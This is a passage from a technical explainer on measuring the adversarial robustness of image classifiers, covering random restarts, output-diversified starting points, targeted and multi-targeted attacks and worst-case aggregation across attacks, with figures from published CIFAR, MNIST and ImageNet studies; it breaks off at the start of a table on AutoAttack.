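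Wang cites limited computing resources and argues that an attack usually fools a model on vulnerable images within a few steps, while extra steps rarely make it succeed on robust ones. Wang acknowledges that the attack misses some borderline images and that the resulting accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than on RobustBench, but considers the comparisons sound because the settings were the same for every model.

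The argument is reasonable for ordinary adversarially trained networks such as the TRADES network, where 980 extra PGD steps broke only 18 more images. APGD also adapts to a shorter run, so a 40-step run is better than the first 40 steps of a 100-step run.

Attacking the original and modified networks with the same settings preserves the difference between them only if the missing 60 steps would break equally many images in both. The 0.5-point estimate can't establish this, because it comes from networks that already had a RobustBench score, and the modified ones did not. Wang also acknowledges that the new layer obscures gradients and can make the output jump. Wang therefore attacks smoother substitutes, tests the resulting images on the modified network, and also runs an attack that needs no gradients. Results from the original networks are a poor guide to how many more images these attacks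 would break if they ran longer.

The reported gains on the two CIFAR datasets range from 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The largest gain is unlikely to disappear with 60 more steps. The smallest, from 42.7% to 43.1% on a CIFAR-100 network, is a difference of ten images out of 2,500. It would disappear if the extra steps broke ten more images in the modified network than in the original.

Wang could justify the shortcut by rerunning the full 100-step attack on the images that survived 40 steps, for both versions of the network, and reporting how many more fail. Images that have already failed don't need another test. About 1,070 of the 2,500 images survive in each version of this CIFAR-100 network, so each rerun would take about as many steps as a 40-step attack on all 2,500.

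The smaller test set also adds uncertainty that longer attacks can't reduce. Wang tests both versions on the same images, so the sampling error in the gain depends on how many images only one version classifies correctly under attack. If there were 100 such images, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, as large as the gain. Using all 10,000 test images would halve the standard error.

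## Random restarts and starting points

When more steps no longer help, an attack may still succeed from a different starting point. PGD contains no randomness after its start, so for a given input, model and group of settings, each starting point leads either to a misclassification or to a failure. Let p be the share of starting points in the permitted set that lead to a misclassification. A run from a uniformly random point then fails with probability 1 − p, and R independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^R. One success is enough to break the input, so

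P(broken after R runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^R

If each run of an attack from a random starting point breaks an input with probability p, then R independent runs break it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R. With R = 50, the attack has a 92% chance of breaking an input with p = 0.05, but only a 5% chance of breaking one with p = 0.001. To have a 95% chance of success, it needs about 3/p runs, or 59 for the first input and nearly 3,000 for the second. The formula holds for any attack with independent runs, including a search over the tokens of a prompt.

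Even a simple model can have a low p. Gowal and colleagues describe a linear classifier with a single input value and three classes, where the prediction changes only at the left end of the permitted range. The margin loss rises towards both ends, so every attack that starts in the right half moves to the right end, where the prediction is still correct. Here p is one half, and an attack with two restarts succeeds 75% of the time.

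### Why accuracy curves flatten

The value of p varies from input to input. If input i has probability p_i, the expected robust accuracy on N inputs after R restarts is

(1/N) · [(1 − p₁)^R + … + (1 − p_N)^R]

where p_i is 0 for an input that the attack can never break. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 images. The attack can't break 500 of them. Of the rest, 400 have p = 0.9, 50 have p = 0.05 and 50 have p = 0.001.

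| Restarts | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected robust accuracy | 63.7% | 57.9% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 51.8% |

Going from 50 to 100 restarts doubles the compute and lowers accuracy by only about half a point. The attack can still break another 4.6% of the images, but an evaluator could easily conclude from the small drop that it has converged. The early restarts break nearly all the inputs with a high p. After that, the 50 images with p = 0.001 yield about one success for every 20 restarts, which is too few to see on a plot.

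Gowal and colleagues observed this kind of stagnation on CIFAR-10 and suspect that random starts are rarely good for some images. Their tuned PGD attack reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 54.05% with 20 runs of 50 steps and to 53.70% with 180 runs of 1,000 steps. The larger attack used 180 times as many steps and fooled the network on 35 more images. With the same total number of steps as the larger attack, aiming each restart at a new target class reduced accuracy to 53.07%.

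### 100,000 restarts on ten images

Mądry and colleagues used restarts to study the shape of the loss. For both normally and adversarially trained networks, they ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final cross-entropy values were close together, without outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, so the runs had reached many separate maxima of similar height.

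From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks.

The experiment gives strong statistical evidence that, for the ten images, random starts rarely lead to unusually high maxima. If none of 100,000 random starts reaches such a maximum, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.003% of starting points lead to one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima could still exist.

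Ten images also provide little evidence about a whole test set. In the same paper, an MNIST network's accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from 93.2% with a single start to 90.4% with 20 restarts. The outcome therefore depended on the starting point for at least 2.8% of the test images, and a random sample of five would include none of them 87% of the time. Starting points that lead to similar loss values can also produce different outcomes, because a small difference in loss can decide whether the model misclassifies an image whose loss maxima all lie near the decision boundary.

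### Restarts against logit pairing

The loss values are sometimes more spread out than this. Mosbach and colleagues tested the logit-pairing defences with up to 10,000 restarts. Besides logit squeezing, they examined clean logit pairing, which makes the logits of randomly paired unaltered images more similar. Both columns of results below come from the long attack described earlier and differ only in the number of starts.

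| Dataset and restarts | Training method | One run | All restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 | Clean logit pairing | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, 10,000 | Logit squeezing | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, 10,000 | Adversarial training | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, 10,000 | Adversarial training with logit pairing | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | Logit squeezing | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | Adversarial training | 7.6% | 6.7% |
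| Tiny ImageNet, 100 | Adversarial logit pairing (released) | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100 | Adversarial training | 19.5% | 16.3% |

With default settings and a single run, the two MNIST networks without adversarial training scored 62.4% and 70.6%, which would make the defences look useful and computationally light. The logit squeezing network fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, with better step settings accounting for 32 points of the drop and restarts for 34. Restarts lowered the adversarially trained MNIST network's score by less than 5 points. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing and adversarial training had nearly the same score after one tuned run, and restarts widened the difference.

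Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of all 10,000 runs for single images on the network with clean logit pairing. For some images, PGD raised the loss above log 10, which guarantees a misclassification among ten classes, only from a good starting point. Plots of the loss around an image showed many local maxima where PGD could get stuck. The concentration of final losses that Mądry and colleagues found therefore doesn't occur on every network, so an evaluator can't assume it for a new defence.

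Restarts on MNIST also reversed the robustness ranking of the two adversarially trained networks. Logit pairing appeared to raise robustness by 1.1 points after one run and lower it by 2.3 points after 10,000 runs. Each figure comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about one point, so the ranking remains uncertain.

Restarts can also lower an adversarially trained network's accuracy when extra steps hardly affect it. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when PGD took 100 steps without restarts. Marius Mosbach then attacked it with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9% accuracy. He used a subset of 1,000 images, so sampling error could account for a point or two of the difference.

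### Starting points with different outputs

Uniformly random starts differ in their pixels but have nearly the same logits. Suppose a logit is linear in the input, with gradient g. Random noise of up to ε per pixel raises the logit through some pixels and lowers it through others, so most of the effect cancels, and the typical change is ε‖g‖₂/√3. In a sign step of size ε, the effects of all the pixels add up, and the logit changes by ε‖g‖₁. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient had the same size, the sign step would change the logit 96 times as much as the noise.

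Tashiro and colleagues use this in the random-direction start mentioned earlier, which they call output-diversified initialization, or ODI. It prepares each run as follows:

1. Pick a random point x₀ in the permitted set, and draw a random weight w_i between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. Compute the normalized gradient of the weighted sum of logits, v = ∇(w₁z₁ + … + w_Kz_K) / ‖∇(w₁z₁ + … + w_Kz_K)‖₂.
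3. Move to x_{k+1} = P(x_k + η · sign(v)), where P is the projection onto the permitted set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once with the same weights, then start the ordinary attack from the resulting point.

Each restart draws new weights. With weights of −0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, ODI mainly raises the second logit and lowers the first, whichever class is correct. The step size η is usually ε, so the two steps can move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other. The normalization matters only under a Euclidean budget, where the method does not take the sign of the gradient.

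To measure how diverse the starting points were, Tashiro and colleagues generated ten for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the distances between their logit vectors on an adversarially trained network. The average was 6.41 for ODI and 0.38 for uniform starts. Two ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43, because every run follows the same loss towards similar outputs.

This also weakens the evidence from the 100,000 restarts. Their starting points were sampled uniformly, so the network probably produced nearly the same outputs at each one, and the search probably covered less than one would expect from so many restarts.

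On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, ODI lowered accuracy to 44.45% in 400 steps per image, while Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD lowered it to 44.51% in 180,000 steps. With 20 restarts and equal compute, ODI lowered accuracy by 1.2 points more than uniform starts did on an ImageNet network, but by only 0.1 points more on an MNIST network.

Tashiro and colleagues also attacked six other CIFAR-10 defences. On five of them, 20 uniform restarts lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points compared with a single run, and ODI lowered it by a further 0.8 to 4.5 points. On the sixth, 20 uniform restarts lowered accuracy only from 59.69% after one run to 56.49%, but ODI lowered it to 39.52%, which moved the defence from third place to last.

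A few uniform random restarts are a weak check on a robustness ranking. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used three random starts per input to test whether its comparison of two attention mechanisms depended on single runs. The restarts raised the attack success rate but didn't change which mechanism was more vulnerable. That conclusion may well be right, but if each start has a 5% chance of breaking an input, three starts will break it only 14% of the time.

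### Learning which directions work

ODI draws its weights without regard to the model. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined which weights led to successful attacks on 11 defended networks. They found a bias that depended on the network, whereas the average weight for each class among the successes would be about zero if every direction were equally useful. On some networks, the successful starts lowered the true class's logit and raised that of the class the network later chose. On others, they raised the true class's logit, which seems to work against the attack. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in those cases.

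Their method uses ordinary ODI for the first restart and adds up the weights of the successful runs, class by class. The sign of each sum guides the later restarts:

- The true class's weight comes from the range −0.5 to 0.1 if its sum was negative, and from −0.1 to 0.5 if it was positive.
- One randomly chosen wrong class gets a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, with the sign of its own sum.
- The remaining classes get random weights between −1 and 1, as in ODI.

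Liu and colleagues compared this with ODI and with a version that reversed the learned directions. Each attack had five runs of 30 steps, in addition to the initialization.

| Defence | Reversed directions | ODI | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |
| Feature scattering | 40.90% | 38.68% | 38.29% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 41.14% | 37.95% | 37.19% |
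| Adversarial pre-training | 55.48% | 55.11% | 54.96% |

A bad start can make an attack much weaker. On the adversarial interpolation network, the reversed directions left accuracy 15 points higher than the learned directions did, with the same loss and number of steps. On seven of the 11 networks, however, the learned directions improved on ODI by less than 0.2 points.

Most of the benefit comes from diversifying the outputs rather than from learning the directions. In a longer test on the feature scattering network, accuracy under PGD was 52.98% with uniform starts, 38.56% with ODI and 37.92% with learned directions.

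### Restarts in a minimum-norm attack

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack, so it needs a different rule for its starting points. At each step it approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves towards that surface, with a pull back towards the original image. The first run starts at the original image. Each later run starts at a random point whose distance from the image is

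min(u, ε)/2

where u is the size of the smallest adversarial change found so far, or infinity if there is none. If an earlier run found a change of 6/255 and ε is 8/255, the next run starts at a distance of 3/255. A result larger than u would be useless, so the attack concentrates its search on the region where it could improve.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* compares 10 restarts with 100 on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each.

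| Norm | 10 restarts | 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Max-norm | 46.18% | 45.47% |
| Euclidean | 36.41% | 35.57% |
| Sum of absolute changes | 33.26% | 29.46% |

Increasing the number of restarts from ten to 100 lowers average robust accuracy by less than a point under the first two norms and by almost four points under the third. In the worst max-norm case, the robust accuracy measured with FAB was 20.3 points above the best attack's after ten restarts and still 17.1 points above it after 100. Using another attack would have lowered the measured accuracy in that case far more than the extra 90 restarts did.

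### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose that an evaluator can afford B steps per image and divides them into runs of K steps. If p(K) is the probability that one such run succeeds, all the runs fail with probability

(1 − p(K))^(B/K)

Doubling the length of each run halves the number of runs, so it helps only if 1 − p(2K) is less than (1 − p(K))². For small probabilities, this means p must more than double. With B = 1,000 steps, suppose p is 0.02 for 50 steps, 0.05 for 100 steps and 0.08 for 500 steps. Twenty runs of 50 steps then succeed 33% of the time, ten runs of 100 steps 40%, and two runs of 500 steps 15%. Runs should be long enough to get past the initial climb, but not much longer.

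The MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues fit this pattern.

| | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Adding 60 steps to a single 40-step run lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Adding 19 more runs of 40 steps lowered it by 2.8 points but took 760 additional steps, over twelve times as many. Lengthening the run was the better first use of compute, and the restarts then succeeded on images where the longer run had failed.

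The best division between restarts and steps also depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues found that Mądry's MNIST network behaves less linearly around its test images than robust CIFAR-10 networks do, and they recommend more restarts for such models. The MNIST network's measured accuracy was 89.03% with 50 runs of 100 steps and 88.21% with 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps.

How widely a single run searches also matters. Yamamura and colleagues found that five runs of their conjugate-gradient attack, with 100 steps each, had almost the same success rate as one run of 500 steps. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the highest-scoring wrong class changed during the search for 42% of images with the conjugate-gradient attack and for 1% with APGD. A long run of the conjugate-gradient attack thus visits regions that APGD would probably need new starting points to reach. *WITCHcraft* (2019) uses random step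 sizes within one PGD run for a similar purpose. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, its advantage over ordinary PGD grew with the number of steps.

Later restarts take less time than the first run because an evaluator can drop each image once a run breaks it. In a test by Yamamura and colleagues on one network, the first APGD run broke about half of the images, and five runs took only 3.3 times as long as one.

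Liu and colleagues reduce computation further by also dropping images that look too hard to attack. After each restart, their attack ranks the remaining images by margin loss and abandons a growing share of those with the lowest values. It lengthens the runs on the others from 25 steps to 50. Together with the learned directions, this lowered accuracy slightly further than AutoAttack on every network they tested, usually with about a tenth of the forward passes. Abandoned images still count as robust. Liu and colleagues call an image hard if their attack fails on it after 2,000 steps, so a low loss predicts that this kind of attack will fail but doesn't show that the image is safe. Evaluators can also use a greedy search to allocate queries.

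Gowal and colleagues suggest a simpler procedure, in which the evaluator tunes the optimizer, loss and step size with one restart, then adds as many restarts as the compute budget allows. This keeps the compute needed for tuning low, but it favours settings that do well on their first run. Tashiro and colleagues found that the first ODI run was sometimes worse than a run from a uniform start, even though ODI was better after several restarts, so an evaluator who tuned with one restart could have rejected ODI. Comparing the settings after about five restarts on a few hundred images would reduce that risk with modest extra compute.

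## Untargeted, targeted and multi-targeted attacks

An attack's restarts can differ in the wrong class they aim for, as well as in their starting points. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens et al., 2019) tested robust networks with three kinds of attack. In the definitions below, z_i(x′) is the logit of class i at an allowed point x′, and y is the true class.

- An untargeted attack maximizes max_{i≠y} z_i(x′) − z_y(x′). The leading wrong class can change during the run.
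- A targeted attack maximizes z_t(x′) − z_y(x′) for one fixed class t. In a random-targeted test, the evaluator draws t at random for each image.
- A multi-targeted attack runs the targeted attack for each wrong class in turn. It succeeds if any of these runs causes a misclassification.

Untargeted and multi-targeted attacks both test whether any allowed change causes an error, so both give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A random-targeted attack tests the much weaker claim that no allowed change produces one particular class. If allowed changes to an image can make the model predict m of the K − 1 wrong classes, a perfect untargeted attack succeeds whenever m is at least 1, but a perfect random-targeted attack succeeds with probability m/(K − 1). On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a perfect random-targeted attack would fail for 99.5% of targets on an image with m = 5.

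Qin and colleagues found the same contrast when they attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet network at ε = 4/255. The random-targeted attack made the network predict the target class on only 0.5% of images, while the untargeted attack made it misclassify 43% of the images it had classified correctly.

The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks can look much smaller when an evaluator measures distance instead of success at a fixed budget. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that forcing a particular class takes only modestly more Euclidean distortion than causing any error, and that the gap narrows as image resolution increases. But a modest extra distance can still decide whether an attack succeeds at a fixed budget. If the nearest error is 3.8/255 away and the chosen class is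 4.5/255 away, a budget of 4/255 is enough to cause an error but not to force the chosen class.

### The "denoise" network

Random targets were a common test on ImageNet in 2018. Xie, Wu and colleagues used them in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) to evaluate a network with extra layers that smooth its internal features. They counted any misclassification as a failure, even if the attack had not reached its target. The table compares this "denoise" network with an ordinary one of the same basic design at a budget of 16 brightness steps. The last row comes from Qin and colleagues, who used 1,000 images instead of 50,000.

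| Test | Ordinary network | "Denoise" network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 62.32% | 65.30% |
| Random targets, 10 steps | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| Random targets, 2,000 steps | 39.2% | 42.6% |
| Untargeted | 6.3% | 7.5% |

The "denoise" network's lead under random-target attacks hardly changed when the attack ran 200 times as long, and that lead was only slightly larger than the one on unaltered images. Both networks had been trained against random-target attacks, the same kind used in this test.

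Gowal and colleagues then compared the two networks under untargeted and multi-targeted attacks that used equal compute. The "denoise" network was still more accurate under the untargeted attack, but the two networks were about equally accurate under the multi-targeted attack. They suggest this is because an attack can reach fewer wrong classes on the "denoise" network. A random target is then less likely to be reachable, and an untargeted run is more likely to move toward a class it can't reach. In both cases, the attack can fail even though an adversarial example exists.

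The choice of attack also changed how four training methods ranked on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues compared the methods on the same network design. Standard adversarial training ranked first under the untargeted attack, with 55.26% accuracy, but third under the multi-targeted attack, with 49.79%. Their own method, which trains the network to behave more linearly around each image, fell only from 54.95% to 52.81% and ranked first under the multi-targeted attack.

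### Two runs on a line

Gowal and colleagues' three-class example from the discussion of restarts, where two runs on the margin loss succeed 75% of the time, also shows the advantage of separate targets. The following numbers reproduce it. The attacker may shift the input by any δ from −1 to 1, and class 0 is the true class:

z₁ − z₀ = −1 + 0.5δ,  z₂ − z₀ = −1 − 1.5δ

Class 1 never overtakes the true class, since its gap is still −0.5 at δ = 1. Class 2 overtakes it once δ is below −2/3. The margin loss is the larger of the two gaps, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. A run that starts to the right of 0 therefore climbs to δ = 1 and fails.

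A multi-targeted attack runs once for each wrong class. The run for class 1 moves to δ = 1 and fails. The run for class 2 moves to δ = −1 from any starting point and succeeds, so the attack always succeeds, with the same number of runs.

Gowal and colleagues also give a harder version, roughly equivalent to changing the second gap to z₂ − z₀ = −6.5 − 7δ. The model still predicts class 2 at δ = −1, but the lowest point of the V is now at about δ = −0.73. Only 13% of starting points lead to a misclassification, and two restarts on the margin loss succeed 25% of the time. The multi-targeted attack still always succeeds.

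### The guarantee for linear models

The same argument applies to any number of input values and classes. Gowal and colleagues prove that a multi-targeted attack finds an optimal point in K − 1 runs if the logits are linear functions of the input throughout the permitted set S(x) and S(x) is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Max-norm and Euclidean budgets give convex sets.

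The proof starts from the fact that the order of two maxima doesn't matter:

max_{x′} max_{t≠y} [z_t(x′) − z_y(x′)] = max_{t≠y} max_{x′} [z_t(x′) − z_y(x′)]

The largest margin in the set is therefore the best result of the K − 1 separate searches. Each search maximizes a linear function on a convex set, where every local maximum is global, so gradient ascent with suitable steps reaches a global maximum from any starting point. Gradient ascent on the margin loss has no such guarantee, because the maximum of several linear functions can have many local maxima. "Optimal" here refers to the margin, not to cross-entropy.

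To measure how often the margin loss fails, Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers, with weights and biases between −1 and 1, and attacked each at an input of zero with a perturbation budget of 1. With three classes and two restarts, PGD on the margin loss succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where a successful attack existed. A multi-targeted attack succeeds in all of them.

PGD failed only on inputs where just one of the two wrong classes could overtake the true one. It succeeded on 92.39% of those inputs and on every input where both could. This is because each run ends at the best point for one of the wrong classes, and it can fail only if that class can't overtake the true one. With more classes, PGD also did worse when fewer wrong classes could overtake the true one. Few can when a model is robust, so this kind of failure tends to overstate the robustness of better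 models.

If the set is not convex, the guarantee fails even for a linear model. Gowal and colleagues construct a case with two input values and three classes where maximizing the margin loss reaches the worst point from more starting points than attacking each target separately does. Shifting the input slightly reverses the result. The perturbation sets usually used for images are convex, but a nonlinear network can map them to non-convex sets of logits, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

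A nonlinear example in one dimension shows how an attack on the margin loss can succeed when targeted attacks fail. Suppose δ ranges from 0 to 1. The gap for class 1 rises steadily from −1 to −0.65 at δ = 0.7 and then falls. The gap for class 2 falls from −1.2 to −1.6 at δ = 0.4 and then rises to 0.5 at δ = 1. Starting from δ = 0.1, the targeted run for class 1 stops at 0.7 and the one for class 2 goes back to 0, so both fail. With small steps, a run on the margin loss increases the gap for class 1 until the gap for class 2 becomes larger at about δ = 0.67, then increases the gap for class 2 until it reaches a misclassification.

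### CIFAR-10 against MNIST

Gowal and colleagues compared the two attacks on the networks by Mądry and colleagues and on two MNIST networks of their own, giving each attack the same number of gradient steps.

| Network | Steps per image | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
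| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 180,000 | 88.49% | 88.89% |
| MNIST, same size | 180,000 | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| MNIST, smaller | 180,000 | 74.13% | 73.56% |

The multi-targeted attack broke 46 more images than the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, but 22 fewer on MNIST with the larger budget. Gowal and colleagues tuned the untargeted attack with a grid search but used fixed settings for the multi-targeted one. The comparison may therefore understate the multi-targeted attack's advantage on CIFAR-10, and the difference in tuning could explain part of its deficit on MNIST.

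They attribute the difference mainly to local linearity. To measure it, they collected each logit's gradient at 100 random allowed points around each of ten test images. In an exactly linear network, each logit's gradient would be the same at every point. The gradients of the CIFAR-10 networks were concentrated in fewer directions than those of the MNIST networks, which suggests more linear behaviour. The smaller MNIST network was also more linear than the two larger ones, and it is the only MNIST network in the table on which the multi-targeted attack performed best.

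On a less linear network, the loss for even a single target can have several local maxima, so each target needs many starting points. With 180,000 steps, the untargeted attack gets 180 starts for its one loss, while the multi-targeted attack gets only 20 for each class. Nine times as many steps brought the multi-targeted attack to 88.45% and 92.05% on the two larger MNIST networks, nearly matching the untargeted attack, which used fewer steps. The explanation fits these results, but it rests on few networks, and the smaller network is also much less robust than the others.

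Croce and Hein found a similar split between datasets in a broader comparison. They ran APGD on the untargeted DLR loss with five restarts, and on a targeted version of DLR with nine target classes. The targeted attack reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but on only two of nine MNIST models. It used 900 steps and the untargeted attack used 500, but the extra steps probably explain little of the difference, since adding restarts on the same loss usually lowers accuracy by much less.

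Targeting the attacks lowered accuracy by 1 to 3.5 points on most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The largest drops, about 12 points each, were on the feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial training networks, whose distorted gradients also hindered other attacks.

Local linearity doesn't predict how much an evaluator will gain by switching to separate targets. On a linear network, separate targets are sure to work, but the margin loss may work too, so the switch may gain little. The network that Qin and colleagues trained to be more linear lost 2.1 points when they switched, compared with 5.5 for a network with standard adversarial training. They suspect that standard training had masked some gradients.

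### Losses for a chosen target

For a target class t, Croce and Hein use

targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. The untargeted denominator, z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, would cause a problem whenever the true class is first and the target is third. The ratio would then be exactly −1 and its gradient zero. With logits of 5, 3, 2 and 0, for example, raising the third from 2 to 2.5 would leave the ratio at −1, but it raises targeted DLR from −0.75 to −0.67. The new denominator needs at least four classes.

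Targeted DLR's rescaling of the logit difference may be unnecessary on an ordinary network. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran 20-step PGD against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using the plain difference z_t − z_y and six rescaled versions. The attack succeeded on 5,219 of the 10,000 test images with the plain difference and on 5,078 with targeted DLR. The plain difference succeeded on all but two of the images where targeted DLR did, and on 143 more. The test doesn't cover networks with extreme logits, for which Croce and Hein designed the rescaling.

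Targeted cross-entropy, which maximizes log p_t, has a different drawback. Its gradient is

∇ log p_t = Σ_{i≠t} p_i (∇z_t − ∇z_i)

so the attack also pushes the target past every other wrong class. An attacker who needs class t has to do this, but an evaluator who counts any error does not. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, point out that the logit margin is the sum of the targeted and untargeted cross-entropy losses. Since log p_t − log p_y = z_t − z_y, the terms that involve all the other classes cancel.

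### Choosing among 1,000 classes

A full multi-targeted attack on ImageNet needs 999 runs per image, or 99,900 steps at 100 steps per run. Qin and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet results because it could take several days even on 50 GPUs. The untargeted version of FAB, the minimum-norm attack described earlier, is also impractical at this scale because it needs the gradient of every logit at every step.

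Croce and Hein therefore attack only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet, so the linear guarantee no longer applies on those two datasets.

On CIFAR-100, leaving out the less probable classes makes little difference. Gao and colleagues attacked the classes in descending order of predicted probability and stopped at the first success. Attacking only the top three classes achieved 99.49% of the success rate of an attack on all 99, in about 3% of the time. Attacking the top five achieved 99.82% in about 5% of the time. If the full attack breaks about three quarters of the images, the top-three version overestimates robust accuracy by roughly 0.4 points. That error is acceptable for a quick check during training, but too large for ranking defences that differ by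 a few tenths of a point.

Attacks succeed far less often with a randomly chosen target than with no target. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) studied attacks that use a model's output probabilities but not its gradients. On an ordinary ImageNet network, two such attacks succeeded on 43% and 81% of images without a target, but on only 14% and 53% with a random target. In longer runs, they succeeded on 79% and 96% of images when they targeted the class ranked second on the unaltered image. Targeting the leading wrong class after a short untargeted phase gave almost the same rates.

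When these attacks had no target, they lowered only the true class's probability. When Tariolle and Yger gave one of them the margin loss, its success rate was 98.7% with or without a fixed target. This suggests that a multi-targeted attack beats the margin loss because it covers several classes, not because each run targets a single class. Their method of choosing a target also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained networks, although they tested only 50 images there.

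The highest logit can still be a poor guide to which class is closest. In the harder one-dimensional example, class 1 trails the true class by 1 and class 2 trails it by 6.5, yet only class 2 is within reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank classes by an estimate of the distance to the boundary:

(z_y − z_t) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_t‖

The numerator is the gap the attack has to close, and the denominator is how much the gap can shrink per unit of movement. For class 1 the estimate is 1/0.5 = 2, outside the budget of 1, and for class 2 it is 6.5/7 = 0.93, just inside it. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact Euclidean distance. Melamed and colleagues tested the formula under max-norm budgets, where the denominator for the exact linear distance would be the sum of the absolute gradient differences.

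Their attack, MALT, computes the estimate for the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs targeted APGD on the nine closest. On some ImageNet images that AutoAttack had failed to break, MALT succeeded by targeting a class ranked only 18th or 52nd by logit. Across nine CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, however, MALT lowered robust accuracy by only 0 to 0.07 points compared with AutoAttack, which is at most seven images per network.

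MALT was also about 3.5 times as fast as AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet. Melamed and colleagues count up to 1,900 forward and backward passes per image for MALT, against 9,727 for AutoAttack. Targeted APGD on the nine highest logits would take only 1,800, so MALT needs fewer passes because it leaves out AutoAttack's other attacks, not because of its new ranking.

Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 left one network's accuracy unchanged at 59.84%, but the attack still tried only nine of them as targets. To find out how many breakable images the ranking misses, an evaluator would have to take the images it failed to break and attack them with all 999 targets, which would be practical on a small sample.

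## Taking the worst case for each input across several attacks

A multi-targeted attack counts an image as broken if any of its runs causes an error. An evaluator can apply the same rule to attacks that have nothing in common except the permitted set S(x). Let c_a(x) be 1 if the model correctly classifies a(x), the output of attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. For N test inputs and a collection A of attacks,

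worst-case robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σ_i min_{a∈A} c_a(x_i)

The minimum is 1 only if every attack failed on x_i. Each restart, each target class and the unaltered image are separate members of A. Including the unaltered image means that inputs the model already gets wrong count as errors. The result is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and adding an attack can lower this bound but not raise it.

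Suppose there are five inputs, and two attacks break two inputs each:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 60% |
| Attack B | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | 60% |
| Worst case | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 40% |

An evaluator who reports only the strongest single attack would give a robust accuracy of 60%, even though the two attacks together break three of the five inputs. No single attack can break more inputs than the whole collection, so robust accuracy under the strongest attack is never lower than the worst-case robust accuracy.

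Averaging over attacks is worse still, because adding an ineffective attack improves the model's score. A third attack that breaks nothing would raise the average from 60% to 73%. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, lists averaging over attacks among the flaws of DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences.

Worst-case accuracy can't be calculated from each attack's accuracy alone, because it depends on which inputs each attack breaks. Two attacks that each reduce accuracy to 60% give a worst-case accuracy of 60% if they break the same inputs, or 20% if they break entirely different ones. Evaluators therefore have to record the outcome of each attack on every input. Carlini and colleagues add that taking the worst case for each input makes defences easier to compare. Otherwise, a paper may report that one defence does better under one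 attack and a second defence does better under another, which means little if one of those attacks is weak.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack applies this rule to four attacks with fixed settings, which Croce and Hein chose because they fail in different ways. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes if every run uses all its steps.

| Attack | Method | Runs per image | Queries |
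|---|---|---|---|
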